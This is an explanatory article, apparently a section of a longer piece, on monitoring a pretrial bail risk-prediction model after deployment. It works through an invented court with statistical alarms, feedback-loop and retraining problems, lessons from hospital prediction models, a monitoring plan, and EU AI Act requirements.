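After the invented court adopts its risk model, the records of new hearings will reveal only some of the model's mistakes. A wrongful release can show up as a failure, but the records can't show that a detention was wrongful because they don't include what the defendant would have done if released. New data can therefore correct risk scores that are too low much more easily than scores that are too high.

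| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Is there an outcome? | Error that can come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Yes | A score that is too low |
| Release | Detain | No | None |
| Detain | Release | Yes | A score that is too high |
| Detain | Detain | No | None |

If judges follow the version of the model that learned from their agreement, the court detains all 600 young people who come alone, so it never observes outcomes that could contradict the prediction that they would fail. Following the model that scores every young defendant at 5% leads to many more failures, but the court can use those failures to detect the model's error.

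### An alarm for young defendants

Suppose the court decides in advance to flag the model if at least 5 of the first 30 released young defendants fail. If the 5% score is right, the court should expect 1.5 failures, and the probability of a false alarm is

1 − Σ C(30, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4, or about 1.6%

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 30 people fail. If judges release everyone and the true rate is 32%, the court should expect 9.6 failures, and the alarm sounds about 98% of the time. A threshold of 3 failures would be more sensitive, but chance alone would set it off 19% of the time.

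On paper this is an excellent alarm. But it works only if judges act on the model's advice. While they still release only the young people whose families came, 5% of those released fail, exactly as the model predicts. The chance of an alarm depends on how often judges defer to the model by releasing someone who came alone:

| How often judges release young people who come alone | Failure rate among released young defendants | Chance of an alarm |
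|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 10.9% | 22% |
| 1 in 5 | 15.4% | 50% |
| Half | 24.3% | 89% |
| Always | 32% | 98% |

In the first row, judges' overrides protect the public but also hide the model's error. After a year, the supervisor would have a report showing near-perfect calibration and a list of 600 cases in which judges rejected the model's advice. The supervisor would naturally conclude that the judges are too cautious and should follow the model more often, which could cause the failures that monitoring was supposed to prevent.

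The court can make the alarm more sensitive by looking separately at people whom judges would have detained without the model. If a clerk records who came alone, the court needs only 10 releases from that group. If 3 failures trigger the alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.2%, and the chance of detecting the true failure rate of 50% is about 95%.

A court can monitor the model even when nobody has identified the cue. Judges enter a provisional decision before the screen shows the recommendation, and the court then follows the people whose provisional detention became a release. In the invented court, all of these people are young defendants who came alone. But judges may be less willing to change a decision they have already written down, so the procedure could alter the behaviour the court wants to measure.

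### Waiting for outcomes

A failure can occur at any time until the case ends, so the court may wait months for complete outcomes. Suppose it hears its 1,000 young defendants over a year and each case takes six months. If judges follow the model from the first day, they release 30 young defendants within 11 days, but the last of those 30 cases ends more than six months after launch. By then the court has released about 530 young defendants, including roughly 320 whom it would have detained before.

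The alarm doesn't have to wait that long, because a failure still counts if the person behaves well afterward. If failures are spread evenly over the six months, the fifth failure among the first 30 people comes after about three months, when the court has released about 270 young defendants. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. After one month, only one or two of the 30 would have failed, about as many as the model predicts for the whole six months. A report that divides failures so far by all releases will therefore show a low failure rate early on, whatever the true rate. Fox and Peterson's early figures for New York's tool had this limitation, since they counted court dates "so far".

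Counting only closed cases may understate the failure rate at first, because a missed court date can keep a case open. It is better to follow everyone released in a given week for the same length of time and report how many still have open cases.

Release rates are available immediately. Before the launch, judges released 40% of young defendants, an average of 12 in 30. If the court investigates whenever judges release at least 18 of the first 30 young defendants they hear after the launch, chance alone triggers an investigation about 2% of the time. If judges have begun to release half of the young defendants who come alone, the overall release rate is 70%, and the check detects the change 92% of the time, within 11 days. The supervisor then knows that the court has started releasing people for whom it has no past outcomes. The higher release rate is not evidence of a mistake, and it may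 be the reason the court bought the model.

### When the response to a score changes the outcome

Hospitals have more experience with a related problem. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) pointed out that staff who respond to a model's predictions may change the outcomes later used to check it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

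The size of this effect depends on how many more patients get treatment because of an alert and how often the treatment works. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a 2026 paper, varies both quantities. In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients who trigger an alert would deteriorate without treatment. If the alert leads doctors to treat half of them and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations, 30 patients deteriorate. A reviewer who compares the predicted 40% with the observed 30% might retire a model whose alerts helped prevent 10 deteriorations.

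Giving released defendants with high scores reminders or transport can have the same effect in a bail court, so the court should record who received this help.

The opposite mistake is to keep a harmful model because it still predicts well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predictions, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

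A hypothetical example shows why AUC, the usual accuracy measure, hides this harm. Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 40 patients with fast-growing tumours and 60 with slow-growing ones survived six months. Under the new policy, only 20 with fast-growing tumours survive, while the other group is unchanged. Deaths rise from 100 to 120, but the model's AUC also rises, from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

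A fall in AUC can also be a sign of benefit, according to the 2025 journal version of the paper. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats high-risk patients successfully, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the model separates them from other patients less well. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a fall in AUC is a sign of harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only high-risk patients. A monitoring report that gives only the AUC before and after launch therefore can't show whether patients are better off.

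They prove a similar result for calibration. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for decisions, because patients' outcomes at each level of predicted risk haven't changed. The result doesn't carry over fully to bail. If the invented court released ten more older defendants with the usual 20% risk, calibration would stay the same but ten fewer people would be in jail. For young defendants, though, unchanged calibration means much the same as in the medical result, because the failure rate among those released stays at 5% only as long as judges ignore the model's advice about people who come alone.

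### Monitoring people whose outcomes the model did not affect

Hospitals could try to avoid the effects of treatment by checking the model only on untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) showed in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that this is valid if the score and other recorded information explain who gets treatment. It can also be valid when doctors use unrecorded information, provided that the resulting bias stays constant, meaning that the difference between untreated patients' risk and all patients' risk at each level of predicted risk is the same from year to year. Any change in risk among untreated patients then equals the change among all patients.

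This second condition helps detect whether a model has become outdated, but it cannot reveal an error that was there from the start. In the invented court, the method detects no change as long as the 27-point gap in failure rates between released young defendants and all young defendants stays constant. When judges begin to defer to the model, the gap shrinks and the observed failure rate rises, so the method indicates a change in risk even though only the judges' behaviour has changed.

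Feng and colleagues use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have long used to detect production faults. It adds up the differences between observed and expected outcomes from every possible starting date, and signals an alarm when the largest total is more than chance would plausibly produce. A running average can hide a recent change because it includes all the earlier cases. If 20 of the 400 young people released by the invented court in the first year failed, and then 32 of the next 100 did, the average since launch would be only 10.4%, but the chart would pick out the last 100 cases.

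It also accounts for repeated checking. A court that applied the 5-in-30 alarm to ten successive groups would have about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model were perfect.

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, heavy trust in a model sometimes delayed detection of a change in risk. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a score above 50%, and risk had changed most among those patients, few of them remained untreated, so the chart had little change to detect. If doctors also began relying more on unrecorded information just as risk changed, the chance of detecting the change fell by up to 30%. The invented court has this problem in reverse, because its information comes from people whom judges release and the error concerns people whom they don't.

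*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), a later study by an overlapping group, compared six ways to monitor a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Three used ordinary records, in which doctors decided who got a follow-up appointment, and three used records in which appointments were assigned partly at random. A simple check that ignored how doctors responded to the model's predictions was sometimes the fastest to detect a problem and sometimes among the slowest. The most reliable method looked for overconfident predictions within subgroups instead of tracking average accuracy.

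Randomising appointments sped up detection when risk had changed for patients with an appointment, but slowed it when risk had changed for those without one, because doctors' ordinary decisions already supplied more data on the second group. The researchers suggest that the subgroup method with ordinary records would be reasonable for their hospital. That advice depends on the records explaining who gets an appointment. A court using the method would have to assume that its records explain who is released, which is false in the invented court.

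### Retraining on the tool's own results

Many developers would respond to an alarm by retraining the model on recent cases. In the invented court, the effect of retraining depends on how judges used the old version. If they overrode it whenever a young defendant came alone, the new data contain another 400 released defendants with 20 failures, so the new model also predicts 5%. It repeats the old model's error, and twice as much data now appears to support it.

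If judges followed the old version, the new data show 320 failures in 1,000, and the retrained model correctly predicts 32% on average. But with a limit of 20%, it now recommends detaining all young defendants, including those whose families came. Suppose judges refuse to detain these 400, whom they know to be safe, but otherwise follow the model. The court then goes through a cycle:

| Year | Score for young defendants | Recommendation | Released | Failures | Score after retraining on that year |
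|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Release | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |
| 2 | 32% | Detain | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | Release | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |

Each new model fits the previous year's outcomes perfectly but mispredicts the coming year's. The pattern of overrides is plausible, since the judges in the mid-Atlantic study also rejected recommendations to detain much more often than recommendations to release. Keeping the older data doesn't prevent the cycle. The original 400 releases and the first two years together give 360 failures among 1,800 people, or exactly 20%, so the model would recommend releasing everyone again in the third year.

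If judges instead followed the advice to detain, the court would have no new outcomes for young defendants. The score would stay at 32%, and the court would jail 680 people who would not have failed.

In hospitals, retraining can make a wrong prediction more extreme. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a machine that does the work of the lungs, which a hospital refuses to patients with a predicted survival of less than 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without the machine they die, and a model retrained on those deaths predicts 0%. If the machine later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer offers them the machine.

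Retraining can also delay an alarm. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 cases after a large change in risk. After a small change, fewer than half of the simulations produced an alarm. This was partly a success, because the retrained models had often adapted to the change before the chart could detect it. In the same study's real data on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, the fixed version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. But adapting to recent outcomes helps only if those outcomes represent the people whom the model will score, and in the invented court they do not.

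A developer can reduce these problems by keeping the original model running in the background, so that the court can compare its scores with those of later versions. Feng and colleagues also recommend using separate cases for retraining and monitoring, because outcomes a model has learned from are a poor test of it.

Even a full replacement may still be affected by the old tool. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a score used in Scotland. Family doctors could already see the third version and might act on it, so the data used to build the fourth may partly reflect their responses to the third.

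### What a random comparison group adds

A court can separate the model's effect from other changes by randomly choosing which hearings show the score. *From algorithms to action* (2022) describes trials that randomise whole groups, such as hospital wards, as the ultimate test of a new prediction model's effect on practice. A court could randomise courtrooms or weeks. Randomising individual cases, as the trial in Dane County did, gives more precise comparisons, but a judge may carry over habits from cases with the score to cases without it.

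Suppose the invented court hears 500 young defendants with the score and 500 without it. Without the score, judges release the 200 whose families came, and 10 fail. With it, they follow the advice and release all 500, and 160 fail. Dividing the extra failures by the extra releases, as in the earlier comparison of two groups of judges, gives

(160 − 10) / (500 − 200) = 50%

This is the failure rate of the people the court released because of the model. The calculation doesn't require anyone to know about the family cue, and it works even when judges follow the score only some of the time. If judges released 1 in 5 of the defendants who came alone, there would be 260 releases and 40 failures with the score. The rate would again be 50%, though based on only 60 extra releases.

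The formula assumes that the model only adds releases. If the model also leads judges to detain some people they would otherwise have released, the difference combines two effects, and the court should report releases and failures separately instead of dividing one by the other. The comparison also provides no outcomes for people whom judges would detain with or without the score. Getting those outcomes would require releasing some of these people, for example by lottery.

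Without randomisation, a court would have to rely on comparisons over time, which other changes can easily distort. Liu and colleagues note that where jail populations fell after a court adopted a risk tool, it is hard to separate the tool's effect from that of wider reforms. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) similarly found that evaluations of hospital models without data from an intervention either measured nothing meaningful, relied on strong assumptions, or gave only a best case.

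Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials can be expensive or unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date when the results arrive. A court that is introducing a tool anyway can use a staggered start as an inexpensive compromise. If a lottery decides which courtrooms begin in January and which in July, the court gets a six-month comparison without permanently denying the tool to anyone.

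### A monitoring plan for the court

The court can't reconstruct a hearing later, so its log has to begin on the first day of deployment. For each case, the log should include the score, the model version, the recommendation, the judge's provisional and final decisions, the reason for any override, and any conditions or help that came with release. A clerk should also note who attended and what else the judge learned at the hearing, even when the judge follows the model. If the court recorded attendance only for overrides, it could not compare those cases with the others. These notes are for checking the model, and developers should not automatically use them as inputs.

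Each report should show calibration separately for recommendations that judges followed and those they overrode. Two of the four combinations of recommendation and decision have no outcomes because the defendants were detained, but the report should still give the number of cases in each. For the model that scores all young defendants at 5%, the first year's report would show 400 releases with 20 failures and 600 detentions with no outcomes, so a supervisor would see that the good calibration result covers less than half of the group.

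How often judges follow the recommendations also helps explain a change in accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend tracking this in hospitals, because a model that seems to overestimate risk while doctors follow it closely may be preventing harm. In the invented court, if judges followed the recommendations closely and there were more failures than predicted, that would suggest the score is too low.

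Courts should also check calibration separately for stricter and more lenient judges. In the invented court, the model gives every released young defendant the same score, but 5% fail under the original judges and 15.4% under the more lenient second group. If the two groups have comparable caseloads, a difference this large suggests that judges are using information the model lacks to decide whom to release. The court could detect this before any judge had deferred to the model.

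Detentions need a different kind of review because they have no outcomes to count. The court could ask reviewers who don't know the model's scores to go through the hearing notes or recordings for 20 detained and 20 released young defendants. They would find that family attended the hearings of all 20 released defendants and none of the detained ones. This wouldn't show whether the judges were right, but the reviewers would have found the feature missing from the model's data and could propose a test of it.

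The court should choose its thresholds before the launch, when nobody has a result to defend. For young defendants, they might be:

| Check | Expected if the model is right and judges have not changed | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases among 30 young defendants heard | 12 | 18 | Find out which releases the model caused, and follow those people closely |
| Failures among 30 released | 1 or 2 | 5 | Stop recommending release for young defendants |
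| Failures among 10 people whose provisional detention became a release | 0 or 1 | 3 | Stop recommending release for young defendants |

One official should have the authority to suspend the recommendations without waiting for the developer to agree. The suspension can usually be limited to the group that triggered it, since the model may still be useful for older defendants. During the suspension, however, judges would go back to detaining all 600 young people who come alone. Half of them would be detained needlessly, and those 300 would not appear in any monitoring report. The court should therefore set a date by which it will repair the model for that group or withdraw it.

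A model that only warns about risky releases also needs a check on how often it warns. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely used sepsis model, which found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it issued alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Staff who see so many alerts may start to ignore even the correct ones.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the law would require part of such a plan. The AI Act of 2024 classes certain systems for law enforcement and the administration of justice as high-risk, probably including bail tools. The Act also bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. That ban has applied since February 2025, so a court would first have to check whether a tool that predicts rearrest is lawful.

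The Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically. Its design must let the people who oversee it understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and override or stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must monitor how it works. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Providers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

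Users must keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. A court whose cases last six months would need to keep the logs longer, or it would delete many of them just as the outcomes became known.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for this category of high-risk system, including those on logging and human oversight, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also requires providers to base their monitoring on a written plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027. For a bail tool, a useful template would have fields for both the number of people without outcomes and the model's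 accuracy among those who have them.
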